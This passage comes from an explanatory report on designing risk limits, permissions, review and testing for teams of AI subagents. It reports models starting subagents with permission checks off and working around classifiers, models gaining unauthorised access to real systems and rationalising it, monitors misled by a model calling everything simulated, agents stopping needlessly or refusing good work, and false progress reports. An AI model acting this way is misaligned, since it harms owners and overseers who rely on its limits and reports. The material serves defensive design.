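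The hardest case is a shared trigger that both causes more orders and makes recovery worse. A supplier might accept one cancellation but refuse 50 on the same afternoon. In the simulation, Mohammadi lowered average recovery during the burst from 75% to 25%. The program kept charging the normal rate, and 59% of runs exceeded the tolerance.

The arithmetic shows why. An order's expected loss during the burst is 75% of its value, but its charge is still 52%, so each dollar of budget now covers an expected loss of $1.44. In calm periods, the figure is $0.48. If x is the share of a full budget that goes to burst orders, the expected loss, as a multiple of the tolerance, is

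0.48(1 − x) + 1.44x.

This exceeds 1 when x is above about 54%.

Raising the charges after the burst starts helps only if the program detects the burst very quickly. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and with a delay of ten, raising the charges made no difference. The agents propose about 2.5 orders per step during the burst. At an average charge of roughly $8,800, they could fill an empty budget in about 11 steps, and it usually fills sooner because routine orders have already used part of it.

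A similar failure could occur in the maintenance system. Suppose a low-disk warning leads one subagent to ask to drop a table and another to ask to delete old backups, including last night's. The program sets a low charge for dropping the table because last night's backup could restore it. Each charge is right if the other action never happens, but the two actions together destroy the data permanently.

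How to price such dependence is an open problem. Mohammadi suggests that owners could declare in advance which actions are likely to fail together, or that the program could look for a shared trigger in the stream of requests and charge more for each further action of the same kind. The maintenance system is easier to handle because it has about four requests per run, so the program can hold them for a while and price them together.

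### Evidence from real agent logs

The simulation assumes that a shared trigger leads many agents to act alike. To test this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 logs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. τ-bench gives agents customer-service tasks, and AgentDojo tests whether agents obey instructions an attacker planted in material they read.

Actions that affect the outside world, such as payments, refunds and deletions, made up 22% of tool calls. Each agent usually took only a few, near the end of its task. A burst of these actions is therefore more likely to come from many agents acting together than from one agent acting repeatedly.

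Mohammadi treated repeated runs of the same τ-bench task as a group of agents facing the same situation. Across 165 tasks, which outside action the agents took depended on the task far more than chance would explain. Some of this similarity is desirable, because agents handling the same refund request should all issue the refund. The result shows that agents in the same situation act alike, but not that they make the same mistakes.

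AgentDojo gives more direct evidence. Mohammadi looked at 35 planted instructions that each appeared in at least 20 runs with different user tasks. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered the same instruction took the same kind of outside action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, since the categories are as broad as "send" and an agent's own task might also have required sending something.

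The agents ran separately in both benchmarks, so the logs can't show how agents respond to one another. They also don't show whether a shared trigger makes losses harder to recover. The simulation exceeded the budget because of the assumption that it does.

### How subagents get their permissions

A shared account can limit only the actions that pass through it. If a subagent can reach the live database directly, its deletions never appear in the account. Agents also have more access than they used to. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access Anthropic would have refused outright a year earlier.

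Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent in Claude Code gets nearly all of the main agent's tools unless its definition lists specific ones. Subagents that run in the background, as most do by default, have fewer built-in tools, but they can still run shell commands and use every outside service the owner has connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. A subagent that only needs to read code may therefore also be able to change the customer database.

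The main agent's permission mode can also override a subagent's. An owner can set a subagent to ask before acting, but Claude Code ignores that setting if the main agent is in one of three more permissive modes. One of them, `bypassPermissions`, skips approval prompts. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that subagents may behave with fewer constraints than the main agent and that inheriting this mode gives them full system access without approvals.

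Permission can also spread from a subagent to the main agent. If a person answers a background subagent's request by allowing an action for the rest of the session, Anthropic applies the answer to the whole session, including the main agent. Someone who meant to let one subagent clear a folder may have allowed every agent to do the same.

Some restrictions can fail without an obvious warning:

- Claude Code ignores a misspelt setting. An owner who writes `disallowedTool` instead of `disallowedTools` gets a subagent with the forbidden tools still available.
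- If the owner hasn't marked a project's folder as trusted, its subagents still run, but without the safety scripts in their definitions. Only a debug log records this.
- Removing the file-editing tools doesn't make a subagent read-only if it can still run shell commands, because those can also change files.
- Anthropic's example script for read-only database access searches each command for words such as "DELETE" and "DROP". It would miss a command that runs a separate file containing the deletion.

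A deny rule in the main settings is the most dependable way to prohibit an action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's software kit checks deny rules before it applies the permission mode, so they hold even under `bypassPermissions`. A list of allowed tools only approves those tools in advance, so under `bypassPermissions` an agent whose list contains only "Read" can still write files and run commands.

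Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, works in a similar way. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that a subagent inherits the current sandbox rules, and that the owner can limit a type of subagent to read-only access. But if the user has loosened permissions during the session, Codex applies the looser setting to new subagents even if their own files specify a stricter one. When Codex can't reach a person for a new approval, the action fails and the parent agent gets an error message, which is the safer default for an irreversible action.

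In Deep Agents, a framework from LangChain, subagents also inherit the main agent's tools by default, and LangChain advises developers to give them only what they need. But according to LangChain's *permissions* reference page, file rules written for a subagent replace the parent's rules. LangChain also explains that the framework allows any file operation that no rule covers. Suppose the main agent has a rule against reading a file of passwords, and a developer gives one subagent a new rule against changing backups. The new rule replaces the inherited one, so the subagent can read the passwords even though the main agent can't. To prevent this, the developer has to copy the parent's rules into the subagent's list.

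A safer design would let a subagent do only what both its own rules and its parent's rules allow. Permissions still would not limit the total risk, because an agent can copy them to its subagents, just as it can copy a threshold.

Claude Code and Codex limit the number of subagents. By default, Claude Code runs up to 20 at a time, in at most three levels below the main agent, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session. Codex defaults to six open agents at a time and one level. These limits slow a burst, but a session can still accumulate risk as old subagents finish and new ones start.

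Models occasionally remove the limits themselves. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found very rare cases of the model starting subagents with permission checks switched off. It also found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission scripts. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, which together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At a rate just under 0.01%, a system that produces 100,000 responses would still have almost ten such cases. The program that approves irreversible actions should therefore apply the same checks to every agent, whatever permissions its parent gave it.

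### The thousand-agent proof

Anthropic's experiment with 1,000 agents, which reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, shows how a very large team can work under tight limits. Martin describes several layers:

- Each agent had its own virtual machine, with no internet access.
- A gateway outside those machines was each agent's only connection. It passed on requests to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database.
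- A classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every shell command and file edit before it ran.
- A separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions offline.

The agents had to prove 60 statements, ending with the theorem itself, and a grader checked the proofs they submitted. No researcher steered the work. The agents used about 2 billion output tokens, a third of the roughly 6 billion used in an earlier effort by dozens of agents, and their proof was a seventh as long. Nobody could have read that much output in the run's 28.7 hours, so the checks during the run had to be automatic.

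Separate machines also solved a practical problem. When Anthropic ran teams of about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. A limit on each agent might not have prevented this, since 100 agents can exhaust a machine even if each uses a modest amount.

The experiment is good evidence that a large team can do difficult work under containment. It is less useful for deciding how to divide a risk budget, because a mathematical proof doesn't require any irreversible action in the outside world. The maintenance system can do most of its work under similar containment, but about four times per run, a subagent needs to change something outside it.

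Small chances of a leak add up across 1,000 sandboxes, and a fault in the one gateway the agents shared could affect all of them at once.

### When a sandbox fails

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. A September assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident. An outside partner had built all the test environments. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but misconfigurations had left the connection open. The models also ran without the security safeguards of released versions.

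The incidents involved four models and seven test runs, all using environments from the same partner. An owner who estimated the risk of each sandbox separately might miss this kind of shared cause. One mistake in a standard setup could open the sandboxes of all 20 subagents in the maintenance system, and the same would happen in every later run until someone noticed.

That can take a long time. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs that Anthropic believed might have had internet access, but missed another set that did. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

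Once a sandbox is open, the next defence is the model's own judgement, but Anthropic found that the models were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task and tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. One model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Another identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

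In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, so these rates would greatly overstate the risk from database maintenance.

But even a low rate matters when one fault exposes many agents. If a setup error opens 1,000 sandboxes and each agent then has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, at least one will almost certainly cause harm. The overall chance of harm would then be about the same as the chance of the setup error, and a better-behaved model would hardly lower it unless its rate of harmful actions fell far below 1%.

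Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. The classifiers in Claude Code's automatic approval mode would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. A program that approves irreversible actions should therefore check which system a command will reach instead of relying on the agent's description.

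Sandboxes can also fail because a model breaks out. Anthropic's July report notes that OpenAI had disclosed a case in which several models broke out of an isolated test environment. A partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so no sandbox had failed.

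Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but treats it as only one of several necessary layers. For the maintenance system, the easiest layer to add is a test before each run. A program inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside address and the live database, and the run starts only if both attempts fail. The owner should also keep the live database's password out of the sandbox. If a subagent then reaches the network through a fault that the test missed, it still lacks the password it needs to delete data there.

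## When a subagent should act, ask or stop

Limits outside the model determine which actions a subagent can take. Within those limits, the subagent decides whether to act, ask someone first or stop. Asking takes time and reviewers miss some mistakes, so a question is worth sending only if the reviewer is likely to prevent enough loss to justify that time.

### When asking beats acting

Suppose a subagent wants to delete a database table. The deletion is wrong with probability p, and a wrong deletion causes the owner a loss of L. Asking a reviewer first causes a loss of c, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay. The reviewer catches a share q of wrong deletions and approves all the good ones.

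If the subagent acts without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the owner pays c every time but loses L only when the deletion is wrong and the reviewer misses the mistake, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − q)L. Asking is better when

pqL > c.

The left side is the average loss that the reviewer prevents. Dividing both sides by qL shows that the subagent should ask when p is above the threshold c/(qL).

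Suppose a question costs $5, or about five minutes of someone's time, and a wrong deletion costs $10,000. In an experiment by Anthropic, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated checker caught 89%. At those rates, asking a person is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 0.37%, and asking the checker is worthwhile when it is above 0.056%. The subagent should therefore ask more often when the reviewer is better. Sending more questions to weak reviewers to make up for what they miss adds very little protection for the money.

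Delay can matter more than the reviewer's time. If the only person who can answer is asleep and the wait costs $200, the threshold for asking rises to about 15%. An automated check that costs a cent is worth running on almost every irreversible action.

Reviewers also refuse some good requests. If a good action is worth V to the owner and the reviewer wrongly refuses a share f of good actions, asking is better when

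pqL > c + (1 − p)fV.

For a deletion worth $1,000, a checker that refuses 1% of good requests adds about $10 to the cost of each question, raising it from $5 to about $15. The threshold for asking the checker therefore triples, to 0.17%.

### When to stop

If the subagent stops, the table stays where it is and the owner gains and loses nothing. Leaving out wrongful refusals, the owner's expected gain from each choice is:

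- Act: (1 − p)V − pL
- Ask: (1 − p)V − p(1 − q)L − c
- Stop: 0

The subagent should choose the option with the highest expected value. For a deletion worth $1,000, acting is better than stopping if the chance of a mistake is below 9%. When the automated checker is available, asking is better than stopping if that chance is below 47%.

The owner's 1% limit on outages would rule out most of that range. If a deletion has a 47% chance of being wrong and the checker misses 11% of mistakes, the request has a 5% chance of causing harm. The subagent therefore needs a second condition, based on s, the action's share of the outage limit. The subagent may act alone only if p is at most s, and may proceed after review only if p(1 − q) is at most s.

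The table combines both conditions. It assumes that every wrong deletion causes an outage and that each of the four irreversible actions has an equal share of 0.25%.

| Chance that the deletion is wrong | Person who catches 13.6% | Checker that catches 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | Up to 0.25% | Up to 0.056% |
| Ask | 0.25% to 0.29% | 0.056% to 2.3% |
| Stop | Above 0.29% | Above 2.3% |

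With the weaker reviewer, asking is almost never the right choice. A person who misses 86% of mistakes can't make a risky deletion acceptable, so the subagent has to stop at almost the same point as it would with no reviewer. The checker lets the system take actions that are about nine times riskier.

A subagent can stop one action without ending the task. If it can't safely drop a table, it might rename the table and leave it for a year, so that if a program still using it fails, someone can undo the change. The rename could cause an outage, but it would be short and no data would be lost.

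### Where the catch rates come from

Claude Code originally required approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the catch rates to support the change.

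Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a test environment. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text was different. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

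The testers' own code wasn't at risk, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, and both people and classifiers would probably do worse on a deletion that looks routine. Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode wrongly blocked safe commands in the study, so the 89% doesn't show whether the checker is too cautious.

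*Approval is not oversight* (2026), by the software company Unless, argues that Anthropic had less commercial reason than anyone to make the figure for people look bad. But Anthropic was announcing a switch away from human approval, which a low figure for people supports.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by a model.

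In the tester study, human review would have added little to the automated check. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had rejected only six of them. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's, so the two tended to miss the same commands. At a 5% catch rate for mistakes the checker lets through, asking a person after the checker has approved an action is worth $5 only if the remaining chance of a mistake is at least about 1%.

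Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is compatible with the study if the reviewer gets few requests and has time to investigate each one, unlike someone clicking through prompts while trying to finish other work.

### Approval fatigue

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. The tester study gives better evidence. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each unnecessary question therefore makes the next one less useful, and under the $5 and $10,000 assumptions, the drop in rejections raises the threshold for asking a person from 0.29% to 1%.

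Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, traces the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that better automation leaves operators with less practice for the moments that matter. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi call the modern version approval fatigue. Neely adds that a compliance report may not show the decline, because the approvals continue as before. He suggests fewer approval requests, a short list of actions that the system never approves automatically, and a second check by a different system.

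Too many questions can also lead people to switch the questions off, so an overly cautious system can become too permissive without any change to the model. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the model run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

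In the maintenance system, if 20 subagents each asked five routine questions, a reviewer would pass 50 prompts about halfway through a single run. If only each run's four irreversible actions went to the reviewer, they would reach 50 prompts in the thirteenth run.

People also seem to pay more attention to some kinds of request. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap suggests that an orchestrator might get a better answer by presenting all four deletions as one plan, with the reasons for each, than by sending four commands at different times.

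### How caution compounds

Even if each subagent rarely stops unnecessarily, together they can interrupt most runs. If a run uses 20 subagents and each has an independent 5% chance of stopping unnecessarily, at least one will do so in 64% of runs (1 − 0.95²⁰). Over 250 runs a year, that is about 160 interrupted runs. To keep interruptions to 10% of runs, that chance would have to fall to about 0.5% for each subagent.

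The effect of a needless stop depends on whether the other 19 subagents can still deliver their work. On average, only one subagent per run stops, so if the rest can finish, the owner still gets 95% of the work. If the orchestrator waits for every result before releasing anything, one needless stop holds up the whole run. An owner can therefore limit how much work a stop holds up by keeping tasks separate, even if the subagents stop just as often.

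Refusals compound down a delegation chain as well. Suppose the subagent, the orchestrator and an automated checker each block 20% of good requests. If they block independently, only 51% get through (0.8³). If all three block the same requests, 80% get through, and two of the three levels add nothing.

Several levels of review can cost far more than the losses they prevent. Suppose a deletion has a 1% chance of being wrong, and each of three levels catches 60% of mistakes. If their misses are independent, the three together catch 94% of mistakes, which saves the owner an average of $94 per request. But they also block 49% of good deletions worth $1,000 each, at an average cost of $483 per request, so one accurate checker would be better than three overcautious ones.

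In its guide to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic suggests adding new text and also removing lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and from the notes and rules that agents carry. Removal matters because these rules tend to accumulate. Someone adds "always confirm before touching billing" after an incident, someone else adds "when in doubt, ask", and nobody has a reason to delete either.

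Subagents sometimes stop needlessly for reasons other than caution. According to the same guide, Fable 5.2 sometimes ends a long task early with a list of remaining work or an offer to continue, and does so more often at lower effort settings. Effort controls how much the model thinks, and Anthropic recommends the lowest setting for fast subagents. Subagents set up this way may therefore stop more often than the orchestrator does. The remedy is to instruct them to finish the work, since relaxing the limits on risk would not help.

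Other layers are outside the owner's control. Anthropic gave the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin, knowing that they would block some harmless work. One of these classifiers could block a subagent that is repairing a security hole, however well the owner has written the subagent's instructions. The orchestrator should record these refusals separately, so that nobody tries to fix them by loosening the rules on deletions.

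### Who should answer

The right person or program to answer a question depends on what the subagent lacks.

| What the subagent lacks | Who should answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of its task, or knowledge of other subagents' work | Orchestrator | Whether "old backups" means 90 days or a year |
| Independent evidence that an action is safe | Automated checker | Whether any program has read the table in the past year |
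| A decision about what the owner wants or will accept | Person | Whether to delete records that customers might want back |

Martin reports that in the thousand-agent proof, the developers told the 999 helpers to expect work from the lead agent and to ask it about any unclear task. This works well for questions about what a task means, because the lead wrote the assignments, but it can overload the lead. If 5% of the helpers had asked one question each, the lead would have had about 50 to answer.

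An orchestrator is bad at spotting errors in its own instructions. For example, an owner might want all backups older than 90 days deleted, except those of customers in a legal dispute. If the orchestrator leaves out the exception and a subagent asks whether to delete all the old backups, the orchestrator will probably say yes. An independent checker with the owner's original wording could catch the omission.

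A subagent can also consult a stronger model. Osmani, who writes about software development, describes a pattern that Anthropic's developer account suggested. A cheaper model does most of the work and asks a more expensive one for advice only on difficult questions, which keeps costs down. The owner would still need to test how often the adviser catches wrong deletions, since a more capable model can miss the same evidence the subagent missed.

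Automated checkers work best when they can judge an action by its target and scope. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A checker can recognise each mismatch by comparing the command with the request, without relying on the model's reasons.

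A subagent needs a rule for what to do when a checker keeps blocking its actions. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which works when someone is there to respond. For a maintenance run at night, a better default is for the subagent to leave the data alone, finish its other work and report the blocked action in the morning. It should never treat the absence of a reply as approval for an irreversible action.

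### Subagents that pause and hand back control

In most orchestrator-subagent systems, the orchestrator can't change a subagent's instructions until the subagent finishes or fails. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this delays help. Suppose a subagent has to run for at least H steps before the orchestrator can intervene, and a problem is equally likely to arise at any step. The chance that help comes within δ steps of the problem is then at most δ/H. If a subagent runs for 50 steps and needs help within five, the chance is at most 10%.

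The PORCHESTRA system lets a subagent pause at any point and send the orchestrator a message describing its progress, what is blocking it and the change it wants, along with the tool results that support the request. The subagent can ask for a different goal, more background, other tools or more steps. The orchestrator then revises the assignment or ends it. If the work continues, the subagent keeps its memory of everything it has done, which a replacement would lack.

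Feng and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks. GAIA has web research tasks, GAIA2 has assistant tasks in which the situation changes partway through, and SWE-Bench Verified has real software bugs. The table gives the share of tasks solved with each of three subagent models, with the best rival system's share in brackets.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
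| GAIA | 71.5% (63.6%) | 78.2% (76.4%) | 77.6% (75.2%) |
| GAIA2 | 47.7% (39.8%) | 53.9% (46.9%) | 55.5% (44.5%) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71% (70%) | 77% (76%) | 79% (78%) |

The average gain is 9.1% relative to the best rival, but most of it comes from GAIA2, where a subagent's original instructions can go out of date while it works. On software faults, the benchmark most like the maintenance system, the gain was one percentage point with each model, which is too small to matter much. The ability to ask seems most useful when conditions change, and a subagent doing a routine clean-up may not need it.

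Even with subagents asking questions, PORCHESTRA cost 36% less per task than its closest rival, a single agent, on GAIA2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Part of the saving came from subagents wasting less effort on plans that could no longer work.

In another test, the researchers took tools away from subagents at random moments. PORCHESTRA recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. They also had the orchestrator check in every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent checks led to faster recovery, but they used more resources and could interrupt work that was going well. Letting the subagent decide when to ask gave better results overall.

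These experiments measured completed tasks, not harm. A request for more tools can also be a request for more authority. If a subagent reports that it can't finish without the live database's password, an orchestrator trying to be helpful might supply it. Such requests should go through the same approval program as a deletion and count against the same risk budget.

Feng and colleagues also used the subagents' requests to train a small orchestrator. A model first classified each problem as coming from the orchestrator's instructions or from information the orchestrator could not have had, such as a change in what the user wanted. Only problems with the instructions became training feedback. The orchestrator's score on GAIA2 rose from 43.8% to 49.2%, compared with 46.1% after training without this feedback. An owner who can't train a model can still read the subagents' questions. If several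 subagents ask what "old backups" means, the owner should rewrite the instruction.

### What a request should contain

A reviewer can assess only what the request shows. *Unless* describes an agent whose user asked it to book a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel any reservation, so it removed the person at the top of the waiting list and moved its user up. A prompt asking the user to approve the booking would not have helped, because the user wanted the booking and could not see the cancellation.

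Context improves automated checks too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode by inserting dangerous actions into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier now also gets information about which changes are unsaved before a command that could discard them.

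For a request to drop a table, the equivalent information would be:

- the exact command, with the name of the database it will reach
- what the subagent searched for signs of use, and what it did not search
- when a program last read the table, taken from the database's own log
- what would be lost if the deletion is wrong, and whether a backup exists that no other subagent is about to delete
- a reversible alternative, if there is one

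The second item prevents anyone from treating a partial search as proof that nothing uses the table. The approval program should supply the third, because a subagent that has misread the situation may also misreport the evidence.

The software also has to pause correctly. Willison built an agent for Datasette, his database software. When one of the agent's tools asks a question, the software suspends the agent's turn and stores the question so that it survives a server restart. When the answer arrives, the tool runs again from the beginning, using that answer. Willison advises developers to ask before the tool changes anything, because a change made before the question would happen twice. To save a database query, the agent has to show the user the full query, its name, the database and who will be able to see it, and it saves the query only after the user clicks "Yes".

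### How well subagents know when they may be wrong

The rule requires a value for p, which often only the subagent can estimate. An agent is well calibrated if its estimates match actual failure rates, so that about 1% of the actions it gives a 1% chance of failing do fail.

Overconfidence is more expensive than underconfidence in this example. With the checker available, the subagent should ask when p is above 0.056%. If it estimates 0.05% when the truth is 0.5%, it acts alone at an expected loss of $50, when asking would have reduced the expected cost to $10.50. If it estimates 0.5% when the truth is 0.05%, it asks unnecessarily, which costs the owner only about 55 cents. A subagent that is unsure of its estimate should therefore lean towards asking an automated checker. This advice applies less well to a human reviewer, whose attention wears out.

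The 92% recovery rate in PORCHESTRA shows that subagents usually notice when something blocks their work. But a missing tool is easy to notice because calls to it fail. A subagent that has picked the wrong table gets no error message, and the test doesn't show whether it would doubt its choice.

Models can also be wrong about what they have already done. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*, a profile of the model in a long-running public experiment with agents, reports that the model flatly denied posting in a chat until the browser history proved that it had. That is a single anecdote, but Anthropic treats false progress reports as a general problem. It advises developers to tell Fable 5 to check each claim about its progress against a tool result before reporting it. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The same instruction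 could apply to a subagent's requests, so that it may write "nothing uses this table" only if it can point to the search that supports the claim.

Testing whether a subagent's estimates are accurate near 0.056% would take more than 5,000 actions without a mistake. As with the charges against a risk budget, it is more practical to set p for broad categories and let the subagent identify the category, because it can recognise "dropping a table from the live database" more easily than a 0.056% chance of error.

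### Whether their attitude to risk stays the same

A subagent could estimate risk well and still treat it differently from one run to the next. The study of paired decisions discussed earlier found that a simple persona alone changed how much risk agents took. The effort setting also changes how often Fable 5.2 stops early, so an orchestrator and a subagent running the same model at different effort settings can behave differently under identical instructions.

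Instructions may need to change when a new model version is released. The guide to Fable 5.2 has a section on reviewing instructions written for earlier models, and Anthropic advises developers to retest effort settings instead of reusing the old ones. AI Digest describes Fable 5's failures as mostly "of caution and small error". An instruction that encouraged Fable 5 to be bolder might make a less cautious successor reckless.

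None of this measures how much a model's role affects its willingness to take an irreversible action. An owner can test this by giving the model the same 50 proposed deletions in each role (orchestrator, subagent and reviewer) and counting how many it would carry out. If the counts differ widely, the instructions should rely less on the model's judgement and more on named categories of action.

### Writing the instruction

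Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* covers instructions for long tasks. Its advice is that developers don't need to list every case in which the model should stop. The suggested wording tells the model to pause for the user only before a destructive or irreversible action, when the scope of the work has really changed, or when it needs something that only the user can provide. That is a good starting point for an agent working directly with a person. A subagent also needs to know the stakes, its own limits and where to send each kind of question. In the maintenance system, its instruction might read:

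> Free at least 200 GB on the billing server. You may move, compress or archive files without asking, because we can undo those changes. Deleting a backup or dropping a table is irreversible, and a mistake costs us about $10,000. Before doing either, send the approval program the exact command and say where you did and did not look for signs of use. Run the command only if the program approves it. Never delete backups of customers in a legal dispute, even if another agent tells you to. If the task is unclear, ask the orchestrator. If the approval program refuses a deletion, look for a reversible way to free the space. If there isn't one, leave the data in place, finish the rest of the task and report what you left. The approval program already includes a safety margin, so do not add your own.

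The first paragraph keeps the subagent from being timid by naming the work that needs no permission. The $10,000 figure lets the subagent judge cases that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a log archive that exists in only one place. The ban on deleting certain backups repeats the owner's words, so the exception can't get lost in a summary. The last line keeps the margin at one level, so caution doesn't build up from one agent to the next.

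Shorter instructions can work as well as long ones. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations might not reveal the loss of a rule about irreversible actions, so an owner shortening a prompt should cut general advice first and keep the limits.

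Limits sometimes have to change while a subagent is working, for example when other agents have used most of the risk budget. With Fable 5.2, editing the original instructions partway through a conversation can cause an error on the next request, so Anthropic recommends putting the change in the newest message instead. That message should state the new limit in full and say that it replaces the old one, or the subagent may try to satisfy both.

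## Testing the whole system for timidity and recklessness

Sensible limits can still make the system timid or reckless, because they depend on estimates of how the agents will behave. To check those estimates, the owner has to test the orchestrator, all 20 subagents and the approval program together, and count useful work as well as harm.

### Why single-agent tests are not enough

Agents in a group can do things that none of them would do alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes OpenAI agents that used exploits shared by other agents on a message board, which let them carry out an attack they might otherwise have failed at. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that group behaviour changes in unexpected, nonlinear ways as groups grow, so a test with five subagents may not predict what 20 will do.

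*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, compared one agent with many in 77 scenarios where several people share a limited resource. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent handles everyone's requests. In another, each person has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. The teams of separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four simulated environments. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 as a share of the best achievable outcome.

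| Environment | What people share | Coordinator | Team | A fix that worked for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | An overnight token budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value, which beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight |
| Merge queue | Testing machines before a software release | 92% | 81% | A lead, a stated order of priority and a decision to drop the last item (97%) |
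| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | Stricter booking instructions (95.3%) |
| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

The same model can be timid in one job and reckless in another. As API-key teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often offered urgent patients a waiting-list place or self-care advice instead of moving a routine appointment. But with group orders, at least one Sonnet 5 agent made a change against another user's explicit request in 74% of runs.

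No single fix worked everywhere. With group orders, letting only a lead agent check out fixed 47% of failed Opus 5 runs, but 46% succeeded when simply rerun. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73%. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding a lead agent without guidance lowered the result from 65% to 38%, while telling the agents the release manager's priorities raised it to 97%. An owner who adds an orchestrator therefore also has to give it clear priorities.

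The improved teams had instructions that the coordinators lacked, so their higher scores aren't evidence that a team is better. The agents also served people with competing wishes. The maintenance system's subagents all work for one owner, so the gap could be smaller in that system.

Paliskara and colleagues are releasing three of the environments as a benchmark called MAMUBench, with 74 scenarios. Running all of them once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. At that rate, 300 test runs would take nearly 14 billion tokens.

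### Measuring harm and useful work on the same runs

A system that refuses everything causes no harm, so a low harm rate means little without a count of the work done. Both measurements have to come from the same runs. Otherwise, an owner could combine the harm rate of a cautious setup with the output of a bold one, and no real system would match the result.

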